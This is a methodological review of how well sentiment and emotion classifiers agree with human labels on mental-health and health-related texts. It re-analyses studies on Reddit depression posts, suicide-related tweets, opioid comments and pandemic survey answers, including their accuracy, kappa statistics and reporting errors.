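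Averaging the tools is the other common remedy. The average of ISAAC's three sentiment scores had a reliability of 0.63, which by the standard formula implies a correlation of only about 0.36 between any two of them. Averaging also keeps any errors that the tools share. The yearly average for posts about sexuality followed Gallup's figures on American support for same-sex marriage between 2007 and 2023 (r = 0.71), but two series that both drift upwards will correlate whether or not they are related. The year-to-year changes did not correlate (r = -0.08), and a researcher asking whether a forum's mood shifted after an event would rely on such short-term changes.

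## VADER and RoBERTa on Reddit posts by people with depression

Sharma and Sirts (2024), in *Context is Important in Depressive Language*, needed a sentiment tool to study how people with depression write on Reddit. They tested VADER and Twitter-RoBERTa, a transformer classifier fine-tuned on tweets, on the same 200 hand-labelled posts. VADER matched the labels slightly more often, but they chose RoBERTa because VADER's mistakes were worse.

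### Where the posts came from

The posts are from *SMHD* (Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of Reddit users who mentioned having a psychiatric diagnosis. Cohan and colleagues found these users by searching for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression". When they checked 900 matching posts by hand, about 96% were genuine. They matched each diagnosed user with about nine controls who had posted in at least one of the same subreddits and had written a similar number of posts.

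Sharma and Sirts studied 1,316 users with a depression diagnosis and 1,316 randomly chosen controls. After dropping posts shorter than 3 words or longer than 200, they had 559,600 posts, averaging 28 words.

Hardly any of these are peer-support posts. Cohan and colleagues deleted everything that users had written in mental-health subreddits, along with posts elsewhere that named a condition or used phrases such as "mental illness". In the remaining posts, people with depression mostly talk about pets, films, relationships and games. The length limit would have excluded many support posts anyway, since the average mental-health post in Hasan and Saquer's data is about 250 words long. Both tools were designed for tweet-length text, so these short posts were a fairly easy test.

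### Similar accuracy, different errors

One of the two authors labelled the 200 posts alone, so there is no kappa to measure how repeatable the labels are. The columns below show how each tool classed the posts.

| Coder's label | VADER: negative | VADER: neutral | VADER: positive | RoBERTa: negative | RoBERTa: neutral | RoBERTa: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (53) | 36 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 13 | 0 |
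| Neutral (68) | 12 | 34 | 22 | 9 | 54 | 5 |
| Positive (79) | 8 | 4 | 67 | 7 | 34 | 38 |
| Total | 56 | 42 | 102 | 56 | 101 | 43 |

VADER classified 137 posts correctly (accuracy 0.69) and RoBERTa 132 (0.66), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Macro F1 was 0.67 for both.

The row labels in the paper's table of precision and recall are in the wrong order. The table gives RoBERTa a recall of 0.79 on negative posts and 0.48 on neutral ones, with high precision on neutral, which would mean that RoBERTa used the neutral label too rarely. Sharma and Sirts write the opposite in their text, and the counts above support them, since RoBERTa called 101 posts neutral and the coder called 68 neutral. The counts reproduce every figure in the table if the "positive" row is relabeled negative, the "negative" row neutral and the "neutral" row positive. About 55% of RoBERTa's labels for the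 full dataset are neutral, which also fits this reading.

| Corrected figures | VADER recall | RoBERTa recall | VADER precision | RoBERTa precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Positive | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

VADER missed about a third of the negative posts, although a reader of the original table would conclude that it missed half. The tools differ most on positive posts, where RoBERTa missed more than half.

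Sorting the errors by type shows why Sharma and Sirts preferred RoBERTa.

| Type of error | VADER | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Called a positive post negative, or the reverse | 21 | 7 |
| Called a positive or negative post neutral | 8 | 47 |
| Called a neutral post positive or negative | 34 | 14 |
| All errors | 63 | 68 |

RoBERTa never labeled a negative post positive, while VADER did so 13 times. Accuracy counts every error the same, but for most purposes labeling a negative post positive is worse than labeling it neutral. If a swap between positive and negative counts as c ordinary errors, VADER's total is 42 + 21c and RoBERTa's is 61 + 7c. RoBERTa's total is lower when c is above 1.36, so it is the better choice for someone who thinks a swap is at least one and a half times as bad as another error.

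That reasoning applies to labelling individual posts. For estimating how positive a whole set of posts is, RoBERTa did worse.

| | Coder | VADER | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | 39.5% | 51% | 21.5% |
| Negative posts | 26.5% | 28% | 28% |
| Positive minus negative (percentage points) | +13 | +23 | -6.5 |

Both tools got the share of negative posts nearly right because their false alarms and misses roughly cancelled out. But RoBERTa found so few positive posts that the balance, the percentage of positive posts minus the percentage of negative ones, came out negative. Sharma and Sirts acknowledge that RoBERTa probably underestimates the number of emotional posts "somewhat", which understates the error for positive posts. Their main analysis compares the same balance between groups. As with LIWC's false positives in the cancer support group, the error cancels out only if it is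 the same size in both groups.

### More positive posts as well as more negative ones

Earlier research suggests that people with depression use slightly more negative emotion words and slightly fewer positive ones. A meta-analysis that Sharma and Sirts cite puts the correlations with depression at 0.12 for negative words and -0.21 for positive words. RoBERTa's labels matched only one of these two differences.

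| RoBERTa's label | Depression group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 27.6% | 21.5% |
| Positive | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| Neutral | 47.9% | 58.2% |

In the LIWC results, by contrast, the depression group used more negative emotion words (0.7% of words against 0.5%), but the two groups did not differ significantly in positive emotion words.

Sharma and Sirts suspected that the extra positive posts were ones with mixed emotions, so they sorted all the posts into four types by whether LIWC found positive emotion words, negative ones, both or neither. LIWC found neither in 71.8% of posts. For each type, the last column below multiplies the difference between the groups by the type's share of all posts, which roughly estimates how much that type contributes to the 4.1-point surplus.

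| LIWC emotion words in the post | Share of posts | Labelled positive, depression group | Labelled positive, control group | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 16.3% | 13.3% | 2.2 |
| Positive only | 15.9% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 0.1 |
| Negative only | 8.7% | 8.0% | 7.3% | 0.1 |
| Both | 3.6% | 32.0% | 34.3% | -0.1 |

The mixed posts contributed nothing to the surplus. Sharma and Sirts conclude that the posts without emotion words account for it, but those posts explain only a little over half. Most of the remaining 1.8 points must come from the depression group writing a larger share of the posts that contain positive emotion words, since RoBERTa labels most of those posts positive whoever wrote them.

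### Does RoBERTa find tone that word lists miss?

Sharma and Sirts take this result as evidence that RoBERTa can detect an emotional tone that word lists miss. This must be partly true. "My brother never rang", from the widower's post, is sad to a reader who knows the context, though it has no emotion word. But the 71.8% figure is weaker evidence about word lists in general than it seems.

LIWC found no emotion words in about 71% of the posts, and much of this is because the posts are short. If 1.2% of words were emotion words, scattered at random, a 28-word post would have none 71% of the time, while a 250-word post would have none only 5% of the time. On a depression forum, LIWC would probably find at least one emotion word in nearly every opening post, though short replies would still often have none.

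The figure also depends on which LIWC categories the study used. Its appendix names LIWC-22, whose emotion categories are narrower than its tone categories. VADER's word list is also broader than those emotion categories. It gave 158 of the 200 labelled posts a positive or negative score, so at least 79% of them must contain words on its list. *AIPsy-Affect* shows how a word list can score a text that has no emotion words. VADER scored its emotional stories differently from the matched neutral ones because of words like "withdrawal" in a story about financial betrayal, or "died" in one about a medical failure.

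More text per person would also reduce the number of zeros. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* compared LIWC with a language model's ratings of people's daily accounts of stress. For sadness, the two correlated at 0.48 on single days and 0.60 when the researchers averaged each person's scores over 15 days. Averaging didn't help with anxiety, where the correlation was 0.08 on single days and about zero for the averages. LIWC's anxiety words, the model's ratings, or both must have been measuring something other than anxiety.

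It is also unclear how accurate RoBERTa is on the posts without emotion words, because Sharma and Sirts checked it only on all 200 posts together. RoBERTa called 16.3% of the depression group's posts without emotion words positive, but it is not known how many of those labels were correct.

### Post length, topics and the control group

Post length could explain the surplus without any difference in tone. The depression group's posts averaged 35 words and the controls' 25, and word count showed the largest gap of the LIWC measures on which Sharma and Sirts compared users. A longer post is more likely to contain something emotional, and so less likely to seem neutral. At the 1.2% rate above, 34% of 35-word posts would contain an emotion word, compared with 26% of 25-word posts. The depression group would then have more positive posts, more negative posts and fewer neutral ones even if both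 groups wrote in the same tone. LIWC's emotion measures are percentages of words, which adjust for length, and they showed no significant difference in positive emotion words.

RoBERTa's low recall adds to the problem. If both groups wrote positive posts equally often, at the coder's 39.5%, a recall only about 10 percentage points higher in the depression group, say 55% against 45%, would produce the whole surplus. A check on 200 posts couldn't detect a gap of that size. That would take about 400 positive posts from each group, or roughly 2,000 labelled posts in total.

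One result counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that longer posts just look more positive. In a regression across topics, the depression group's balance of positive and negative posts tended to be worse on topics where its posts were longer than the controls'. But the balance subtracts negative posts from positive ones, so the regression can't show whether length increases both.

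The groups also wrote about different topics, with the depression group writing more about animals, relationships, books and films, and the controls more about game items for trade, ammunition, cars and football. Offers to trade game items are usually neutral, whoever writes them. But topic can't fully explain the difference in sentiment, because the groups also differed within topics. Among posts about animals, 28.0% of the depression group's and 19.1% of the controls' were positive. Among posts about relationships, similar shares were positive (14.4% and 13.4%), but 46.4% of the depression group's were negative, compared with 31.3% of the controls'. The paper's third example, US elections, must contain a misprint, because the percentages shown differ by +58.3 points but the paper reports a difference of -5.0.

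Cohan and colleagues' choice of controls might matter as well. They deleted posts that mentioned mental health from the diagnosed users' histories, but they excluded any control who had ever written such a post. They did this because diagnosed users were more likely than others to use words like "depressed" in almost every subreddit, even r/politics. People who have written at least 50 posts without using any of these words may write less about feelings of any kind. If so, the control group would look less emotional than ordinary Reddit users, and the depression group would look more emotional by comparison.

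Smirnov and colleagues found higher error rates for men's posts than for women's, which could also matter if the depression group had more women. But this is unlikely to explain much of the surplus, which is about 20% in relative terms. They estimated that the difference in error rates changed the share of posts detected by more than 10% in about half of the cases they tested, but they were comparing a group made up entirely of women with one made up entirely of men. The gender gap between the two groups here would be far smaller.

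The significance test doesn't help decide between these explanations. It treats all 559,600 posts as independent, although they come from 2,632 people, so almost any difference would be significant.

### Anger words in positive posts

Sharma and Sirts calculated the difference in balance between the groups for each of about 4,200 topics, then used a regression to predict it from differences in 63 LIWC measures. The model explained 26.6% of the variation. Oddly, greater use of anger and sadness words by the depression group went with a more positive balance.

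Sharma and Sirts suggest that posts with mixed emotions could account for this. In one of their examples, the writer praises a piece of art that is also causing them a great deal of frustration, and RoBERTa labelled the post positive. LIWC's errors probably contribute too. Sharma and Sirts give the example of "Rita Madder is freaking great", which gets a high anger score because of the surname.

There is also a simpler statistical explanation. LIWC counts anger and sadness words as negative emotion words too, and the regression includes all three categories, with coefficients of -1.70 for negative emotion, +0.97 for anger and +0.71 for sadness. The anger coefficient therefore shows what happens when a group uses more anger words and fewer other negative words, while its overall rate of negative emotion words stays the same. A positive coefficient may mean only that anger words go with a less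 negative balance than anxiety words do, so it doesn't show that angry posts are positive.

Mixed posts made up only 3.6% of this data, but they would be common among the longer posts on a support forum. In the depression group, RoBERTa labelled 32.0% of them positive, 41.8% negative and 26.1% neutral. If a post contains both gratitude and despair, its single label depends heavily on which part the classifier weights more. The 200 labelled posts probably included only about seven mixed posts.

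### Comparisons on support forums in 2025 and 2026

The closest comparison on peer-support posts is by Li and colleagues, who had five experts label 200 posts from an asthma community. They tested the word-list tools and four versions of BioBERT, a BERT model pretrained on biomedical text, each fine-tuned on tweets in a different way. They fine-tuned one version on about 194,000 tweets, some from the competition that supplied Twitter-RoBERTa's sentiment labels.

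| 200 asthma posts | VADER | BioBERT, fine-tuned on 194,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 59.5% |
| Recall, positive posts | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Precision, positive posts | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Recall, negative posts | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Recall, neutral posts | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Posts called neutral (experts: 41) | 22 | 91 |

The pattern was much the same as on the posts by people with depression. Accuracy was almost identical, VADER called too few posts neutral, and the transformer called far too many neutral but was usually right when it called one positive. The three other versions of BioBERT were about as accurate overall and also missed nearly half of the positive posts, but they called fewer posts neutral and found more of the negative ones. So a transformer's bias towards neutral depends partly on its training tweets and may differ between models. Language models given the experts' codebook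 in the prompt matched 82% to 87% of the labels, so the posts were clear enough for a program to do better.

Two other studies report much higher accuracy. *Temporal evolution of digital health communication in Rheumatoid Arthritis* found that VADER outperformed a fine-tuned RoBERTa on Reddit posts about arthritis, at 89.7% against 82.5%. VADER's accuracy there was higher than the best agreement between any two experts in Li and colleagues' study, which was 86%, so the arthritis labels were probably easier to match than expert judgements of support posts usually are. In *Sentiment trajectory modeling in mental health discussions via transformer-based analysis*, Shaina U, Murugan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on comments from eight mental-health subreddits and report 92% accuracy on real comments. Training on the same kind of text probably explains much of the gap between this 92%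 and the 66% for Twitter-RoBERTa. The 92% applies to their model on those forums, and a researcher who downloads Twitter-RoBERTa shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

Some studies choose a tool based on the correlations between tools. *Reddit and rare diseases* scored posts in subreddits for people with myositis, a rare muscle disease. VADER and TextBlob correlated at only 0.42. The researchers averaged the two scores and took the average's correlations with VADER (0.80) and TextBlob (0.84) as a sign of a more stable measure. But an average always correlates with its own parts. If two equally weighted scores on the same scale correlate at r, their average correlates with each of them at √((1 + r) / 2), which is 0.84 when r is 0.42. The result would be the same if both tools were mostly measuring noise.

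In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a RoBERTa sentiment classifier labeled 89 of 279 app reviews neutral, while two human coders labeled 41 neutral. Twitter-RoBERTa's tendency to label emotional text neutral could also carry over to models trained on its output. *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* used a newer version of Twitter-RoBERTa to create sentiment labels for posts from suicide and mental-health forums, then trained a new model on those labels. If the newer version still misses half of the positive posts, the new model will learn to label many hopeful and grateful messages neutral.

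## Emotion classifiers on suicide-related tweets

Naming the emotion in a post is harder than sorting posts into positive, negative and neutral, and a wrong label matters more when the writer may be suicidal. Schoene, Ramachandranpillai and colleagues (2024), in *All Models are Wrong, But Some are Deadly*, compared three popular emotion classifiers with human labels on 3,977 tweets. By their measure, all three agreed with the human labels less often than expected by chance. Judging from the paper's numbers, part of this result seems to come from the statistic and the choice of labels, and part may come from a processing mistake.

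### The tweets and their labels

The tweets come from TWISCO, a dataset designed to separate people's own suicidal feelings from other mentions of suicide. *Classifying Suicide-Related Content and Emotions on Twitter Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) introduced the dataset. Human coders gave each tweet one content label.

| Content | Tweets |
|---|---|
| Not relevant to suicide | 2,497 |
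| Writer's own suicidality | 443 |
| Philosophical or religious discussion | 309 |
| News, case studies or stories | 291 |
| Humorous use | 165 |
| Facts about suicide | 131 |
| Worry about someone else | 90 |
| Where to get help | 51 |

Only 13% of the tweets, those about the writer's own suicidality or worry about someone else, look much like peer-support posts. Even those are short public messages, whereas support-forum members write to people who expect such disclosures.

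The coders also gave each tweet one emotion: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. They used neutral both when a tweet showed no clear emotion and when they were unsure. Along with anger and sadness, it was one of the most common labels even for tweets about the writer's own suicidality. A program that copied the coders perfectly would still call many suicidal tweets neutral, so its emotion labels would be a poor guide to risk. Schoene and colleagues do not report a kappa for agreement between the coders, so it is unclear how well any program could be expected to do.

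### What the classifiers returned

All three classifiers came from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models. DistilRoBERTa is the Hartmann classifier described earlier. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT that its developer fine-tuned on tweets labelled with emotions, and Twitter-RoBERTa is the four-emotion classifier trained on TweetEval. The bottom two rows of the table show the actual sum of each column and the reported kappa.

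| Emotion | Human coders | DistilRoBERTa | DistilBERT | Twitter-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,576 | 207 | - | - |
| Sadness | 769 | 1,057 | 2,082 | 201 |
| Anger | 554 | 481 | 1,354 | 428 |
| Joy | 532 | 251 | - | 1,537 |
| Surprise | 226 | 1,547 | 24 | - |
| Disgust | 197 | 376 | - | - |
| Fear | 123 | 58 | 1,121 | - |
| Sum | 3,977 | 3,977 | 4,581 | 2,166 |
| Kappa with coders | | -0.09 | -0.13 | -0.05 |

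The coders most often labelled tweets neutral, while the classifiers most often chose surprise, sadness and joy respectively. The coders' labels varied with the tweets' content. For example, they labelled humorous tweets mostly neutral or joyful. Each classifier, however, gave much the same mix of emotions whatever the tweets were about. Schoene and colleagues conclude that the classifiers miss context, and they question whether such tools are useful for detecting suicidal thoughts.

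### Labels the classifiers didn't have

Two of the classifiers could not match the coders on about half of the tweets. DistilBERT has no label for neutral or disgust, which the coders gave to 1,773 tweets (45%). Twitter-RoBERTa also lacks labels for fear and surprise, so it could not match the coders on 2,122 tweets (53%).

This limits how high kappa can go. If Twitter-RoBERTa had correctly labeled every tweet it could and spread its labels over the remaining tweets in the same proportions, its kappa would have been about 0.31, and DistilBERT's about 0.45. On the scale that Rahman and colleagues quote, those values would count as only fair and moderate agreement.

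Schoene and colleagues also recoded DistilBERT's "love" and Twitter-RoBERTa's "optimism" as joy. That may work for ordinary tweets, but an optimistic tweet in this dataset could be one urging people to hold on and call a helpline, which coders could reasonably label neutral.

DistilRoBERTa has the same seven labels as the coders, so Schoene and colleagues rightly cite its poor result as evidence that mismatched labels are not the whole explanation. The mismatch is also avoidable. Cardiff NLP's *twitter-roberta-base-emotion-latest*, the successor to Twitter-RoBERTa, adds fear, disgust and surprise. It still has no neutral label, but it can assign several labels to a tweet or none, and a researcher could count "none" as neutral.

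### Why the kappas are below zero

The study used Fleiss' kappa, which pools the label frequencies of the coders and the classifier to estimate how often they would agree by chance. The coders labeled 40% of tweets neutral and DistilRoBERTa labeled 5% neutral, so the formula treats both as using that label 22% of the time. Pooling overstates chance agreement when two raters use the labels at very different rates.

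| DistilRoBERTa and the coders | Share of tweets |
|---|---|
| Chance agreement under Fleiss' kappa | 18.5% |
| Agreement if DistilRoBERTa's labels were shuffled at random | 12.5% |
| Actual agreement, worked out from the reported kappa | 11.3% |

The labels actually agree on about 451 tweets, compared with 495 for a random shuffle. Cohen's kappa, which keeps the two sets of frequencies separate, would be (0.113 - 0.125) / (1 - 0.125), or about -0.01. So DistilRoBERTa did roughly as well as guessing, and most of the "worse than chance" result comes from the choice of statistic.

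That is still a very bad result for a classifier with the right labels. Hugging Face's *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base* reports 66% accuracy on test data drawn from the same sources as its training data, compared with 14% for guessing. *Distilbert-base-uncased-emotion*, also on Hugging Face, reports 93.8% for DistilBERT on its own Twitter data. Accuracy normally falls on unfamiliar text, but a fall to chance is surprising.

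### A possible mix-up of labels

One possible cause is a processing error. A classifier outputs a list of numbers, and a separate list maps each number to an emotion. Pairing the output with the wrong list would make a working classifier look useless. The paper doesn't describe this step or link to any code, so nothing in it rules out such an error. The explanation below is inferred from the printed results.

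DistilRoBERTa's counts for neutral and surprise appear to be swapped. It labelled 1,547 tweets surprise and 207 neutral, while the coders labelled 226 surprise and 1,576 neutral. Swapping them back would bring both counts within 30 of the coders'. A swap would also fit the classifier's behaviour in *AIPsy-Affect*, where it gave neutral texts a low average probability of being emotional. In this study, by contrast, it supposedly found emotion in 95% of the tweets, most of which had nothing to do with suicide. However, the sample code on the classifier's page returns the emotion names along with the scores, so a swap would mean that the researchers attached the names themselves. The match could also be a coincidence.

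For Twitter-RoBERTa, Cardiff NLP's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Emotion Recognition* gives sample code that downloads the label names from a separate file, which leaves more room for error. The paper also seems to confuse Twitter-RoBERTa with DistilBERT in places. In one example, Twitter-RoBERTa returns surprise, a label it doesn't have, and DistilBERT returns joy, although its count for joy is blank. Both results would be possible if the classifiers' names were swapped. The text also describes DistilBERT as favouring anger and joy, which fits the counts printed for Twitter-RoBERTa. If the names are mixed up, the kappas of -0.05 and -0.13 may be assigned to the wrong classifiers.

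The paper must contain other errors too. It gives a total of 3,977 for every column, but the DistilBERT and Twitter-RoBERTa columns add up to 4,581 and 2,166. No regrouping of their seven counts adds up to 3,977, so at least one count must be wrong or missing.

Wrong emotion names can't explain why each classifier gave the same mix of emotions to every kind of tweet. If a working classifier's "neutral" were misnamed "surprise", jokes and disclosures would still get different mixes, but under the wrong names. Attaching the predictions to the wrong tweets, for example by sorting one file and not the other, would produce both the constant mix and the near-chance agreement. It's also possible that the predictions were matched to the right tweets and the classifiers reacted to words like "suicide" and "die", which appear in jokes, news and disclosures alike.

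Rerunning DistilRoBERTa on the tweets would probably settle the question. However, the dataset contains only tweet IDs, so anyone repeating the test would have to download the text again and would lose any tweets deleted since then.

### Was LIWC closer to the human labels?

Schoene and colleagues also say that LIWC matches human judgements better than the classifiers do. They base this on two tweets. In one, the writer says they want to die more than anything. The coders chose sadness, and LIWC showed sadness and negative emotion, along with excitement. The other is a joke that compares something to wanting suicide without the dying. The coders chose joy, and LIWC also showed joy.

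Both tweets came from the set that all three classifiers had labelled wrongly, so the comparison was bound to favour LIWC. Two tweets that LIWC got wrong and a classifier got right could have been found just as easily. A fair test would use a fixed rule to turn LIWC's scores into one emotion for each of the 3,977 tweets, then compute kappa as for the classifiers.

The analysis of the two tweets is also doubtful. Schoene and colleagues read a high Tone score as a sign of intense emotion, but Tone runs from negative to positive. A high score for the joke would mean that LIWC rated its wording as positive, which is odd for a sentence about suicide. Joy, excitement and neutral arousal are not usual LIWC emotion categories, so another dictionary may have produced those scores. LIWC may match human judgments of suicide-related tweets better than these classifiers do, but two examples are too few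 to show it.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No published study seems to have retested these tweets with newer models. Language models do clearly better than chance in tests on similar text, so the below-chance result has not held up as a general finding. But their accuracy on emotion is still modest, and the highest scores come from data that people didn't label.

Two of the tests used DepressionEmo, the dataset of posts from depression, loneliness and suicide forums that four older models labelled. Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, tested nine language models with a simple prompt and no worked examples. The best, Gemma 3 27B, had a macro F1 of 0.70, against 0.76 for the best classifier trained on the dataset. Gulino and Petrucci describe the dataset's machine-made labels as manual. Rahman and colleagues gathered some of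 the posts by searching for words such as "lonely" and "suicide", which probably makes the corresponding labels easier to assign. Their own classifiers did best on suicide intent.

Gulino and Petrucci then ran Gemma on 469,692 posts from four mental-health subreddits and combined the labels into a severity score. Suicide intent adds 3 points, hopelessness and worthlessness add 2 each, and the other five emotions add 1 each. A total of 7 or more is "severe", so a post labelled sad, lonely, empty, hopeless and worthless counts as severe without a suicide-intent label. About 43% of posts in r/depression scored as severe, compared with 3% in r/anxiety.

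Suicide intent adds 3 points to the score, so it was bound to be common among posts scoring above 7, yet they take its high rate there as evidence that the score works. They modelled the cut-offs on clinical depression scales but didn't compare the scores with anyone's answers to such a scale.

In *Towards Efficient and Robust Linguistic Emotion Diagnosis for Mental Health*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B on the same dataset. With plain prompts, macro F1 was 0.58 to 0.65, and the models returned exactly the right set of labels for only 11% to 12% of posts. Exact matches are hard to get when a post can have up to eight labels. A system that repeatedly rewrote and retested the prompt raised macro F1 to 0.70 to 0.77 and exact matches to 27% to 30%.

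Some of that gain probably would not carry over to new posts. Zhang and colleagues' formula for choosing prompts scores them on the test posts, so the final prompt may be tailored to those posts.

Performance against human labels was lower, though on a harder task. *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which programs labelled the mental states in Reddit users' posts. *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry for identifying specific states, which took a majority vote over seven predictions from three language models. The entry's macro F1 was 0.44, against 0.25 for the organizers' baseline.

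The score combines emotions with behaviour, thoughts and desires, so it doesn't measure how well the models did on emotion alone. The test set also covered only 10 users. But the models clearly tended to mark too many states as present. In the posts that Ziaei Bideh and colleagues set aside to choose between methods, human annotators marked 292 states, and one model run marked 555. At least 263 of those 555 were wrong, so the run's precision was at most 53%.

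*Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025) found the opposite error in official records of suicide deaths. Its language models missed more than 70% of the cases in which human coders had recorded a depressed mood, a mental-health problem or earlier suicidal thoughts. Officials write those records about someone else, so the result may not apply to first-person posts. It does show that the text and the coding rules can affect whether a model finds too much or too little.

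Detecting suicidal posts is a different task from naming emotions, and training on relevant text helps a lot. In *Reading Between the Signs* (2025), a test on adolescents' forum posts, the best prompt without training examples had a weighted F1 of 0.74 but a recall of only 0.34. After fine-tuning on labelled posts from the forum, Llama 3 8B had an F1 of 0.96. Its F1 was still 0.88 on posts that used the language of suicide without reporting the writer's own suicidality, the distinction that TWISCO's content labels were meant to capture.

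Researchers have kept using emotion classifiers on suicide forums without such checks. Zhu (2024), in *User Dynamics and Thematic Exploration in r/Depression During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, used a model trained on GoEmotions to score r/depression posts by people who had also posted in r/SuicideWatch. The study reports that the most common symptoms, including suicidal thoughts and a negative view of oneself, were all associated with disappointment. The team checked 500 labels for suicidal thoughts by hand, but the methods section describes no similar check of the emotion scores. Disappointment is also one of the least reliable GoEmotions labels. *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* also lacks this check. The human labels in its dataset cover only the writers' mental-health conditions, so they can't be used to check the classifier's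 emotion labels.

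## Word lists and language models against human labels on health comments

Three studies have each run word lists and a language model on the same set of health-related texts and compared both with human coders. The texts were comments under news videos, answers to pandemic surveys, and students' accounts of their mental health. None came from a support forum, so the exact scores won't carry over to peer-support posts, but some of the errors probably will.

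He and Zheng (2019), in *How Do General-Purpose Sentiment Analyzers Perform*, found that VADER's F1 fell from 0.65–0.76 on general tweets to 0.42–0.53 on tweets about US health reform and the HPV vaccine. Any two of the three tools in the study agreed on the label for only 30% to 47% of the health tweets.

### Comments on the opioid crisis

Gandy and colleagues collected YouTube comments from 20 popular CNN and Fox News videos about the opioid epidemic. A human coder read each comment in the context of the discussion and judged the commenter's attitude towards the video or another comment. A second coder checked a subset and agreed well (kappa 0.73). The team dropped the neutral and unclear comments, more than a third of the total. Of the remaining 5,533, 88% were negative.

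They then scored the comments with VADER, LIWC-22's Tone, ChatGPT 4.0 and TEXT2DATA, a spreadsheet add-on whose makers don't explain how it works. TEXT2DATA failed to score 514 comments.

| | VADER | TEXT2DATA | LIWC Tone | ChatGPT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments labelled negative (coder: 88%) | 71% | 67% | 82% | 98% |
| Negative comments found | 76% | 72% | 85% | 99% |
| Positive comments found | 65% | 72% | 44% | 8% |
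| Accuracy | 75% | 72% | 80% | 88% |
| Kappa with the coder | 0.254 | 0.225 | 0.233 | 0.105 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | - |

The percentages of comments found come from the study's counts, because its "specificity" column is mislabelled. The column's 0.94 for VADER is the share of VADER's negative labels that were right.

All the kappas are low. ChatGPT had the highest accuracy but the lowest kappa because it labelled nearly every comment negative. A program that labelled every comment negative would have got five more comments right than ChatGPT did.

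ChatGPT's result may reflect the study's set-up more than the model's ability. Gandy and colleagues uploaded their codebook and the comments as files, and the first two attempts failed. They suspect that ChatGPT classified comments by looking for words that the codebook listed as positive or negative. The chat version could write and run programs on uploaded files, so it may have used a keyword search, in effect another word list, instead of having the language model classify each comment.

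The coder's labels and the tools' scores also measured different things. One commenter was pleased that kratom, a herbal drug, had got them off pain medication. The coder marked the comment positive, but VADER scored it as negative, probably because it mentions pain twice. Members of recovery forums often write this kind of sentence. All the tools also tended to make the opposite error, treating sarcastic sympathy for drug users as sincere.

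### Estimating percentages and labelling single comments

Gandy and colleagues recommend VADER for telling negative comments from positive ones and LIWC's Tone for estimating what share of comments is negative.

The area under the ROC curve measures how well a tool ranks comments from negative to positive. VADER's 0.80 means that it scores a randomly chosen positive comment above a randomly chosen negative one about 80% of the time. This figure doesn't depend on where the cut-off between positive and negative is placed. VADER ranked comments over 100 characters long more accurately, perhaps because they contain more words from its list.

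The share of comments counted as negative depends heavily on the cut-off. VADER gave 56% of comments a negative score and another 15% a score near zero. The 71% in the table is the sum of the two, so the study seems to have counted the near-zero comments as negative.

How accurately a tool estimates the percentage of negative comments depends on whether its two kinds of error cancel out. LIWC labelled 729 negative comments positive and 373 positive comments negative, so its count of negative comments was only 356 too low. VADER labelled 1,178 negative comments positive and 230 positive comments negative, so its count was 948 too low. LIWC's individual labels were still unreliable, since only 28% of the comments it labelled positive were positive.

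How well the errors cancel depends on the mix of comments. If p is the true share of negative comments, a tool will report

p × (share of negative comments it finds) + (1 - p) × (share of positive comments it mislabels as negative).

The next table applies this formula to other mixes, assuming that each tool's error rates stay the same.

| True share negative | VADER reports | LIWC Tone reports | ChatGPT 4.0 reports |
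|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 71% | 82% | 98% |
| 60% | 59% | 74% | 96% |
| 30% | 47% | 65% | 94% |

LIWC did best on the opioid comments largely because so many of them were negative. Comments without tone words probably counted as negative by default, which was usually right in this dataset. On a forum where most replies are kind, LIWC would greatly overstate the share of negative replies.

### Answers to two pandemic surveys

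The pandemic surveys can be used to test that prediction. In *A Comparison of ChatGPT and Fine-Tuned Open Pre-Trained Transformers (OPT)*, Lossio-Ventura, Weger and colleagues (2024) used free-text answers from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) survey and a Stanford University survey. They split the answers into sentences and had three people label 500 from each survey as positive, neutral or negative. All three agreed on 68% of the NIH sentences (kappa 0.63) and 77% of the Stanford sentences (kappa 0.76).

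They compared eight existing tools with two language models. One was OPT, an open model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on a small set of labelled sentences (they had labelled 260 in all). The other was ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, which they simply asked for the sentiment of each sentence.

| Tool | Type | Accuracy, NIH | Accuracy, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | Word list | 43% | 46% |
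| LIWC 2015 Tone | Word list | 45% | 54% |
| NLPTown | Transformer trained on product reviews | 45% | 54% |
| Stanza | Older neural network | 63% | 50% |
| SentiStrength | Word list with grammar rules | 65% | 54% |
| VADER | Word list with grammar rules | 66% | 58% |
| Pysentimiento | Transformer trained on tweets | 78% | 64% |
| TweetEval's RoBERTa | Transformer trained on tweets | 78% | 72% |
| OPT, better of two versions | Fine-tuned language model | 80% | 82% |
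| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Language model, no training examples | 86% | 87% |
| Most common label every time | | 46% | 47% |

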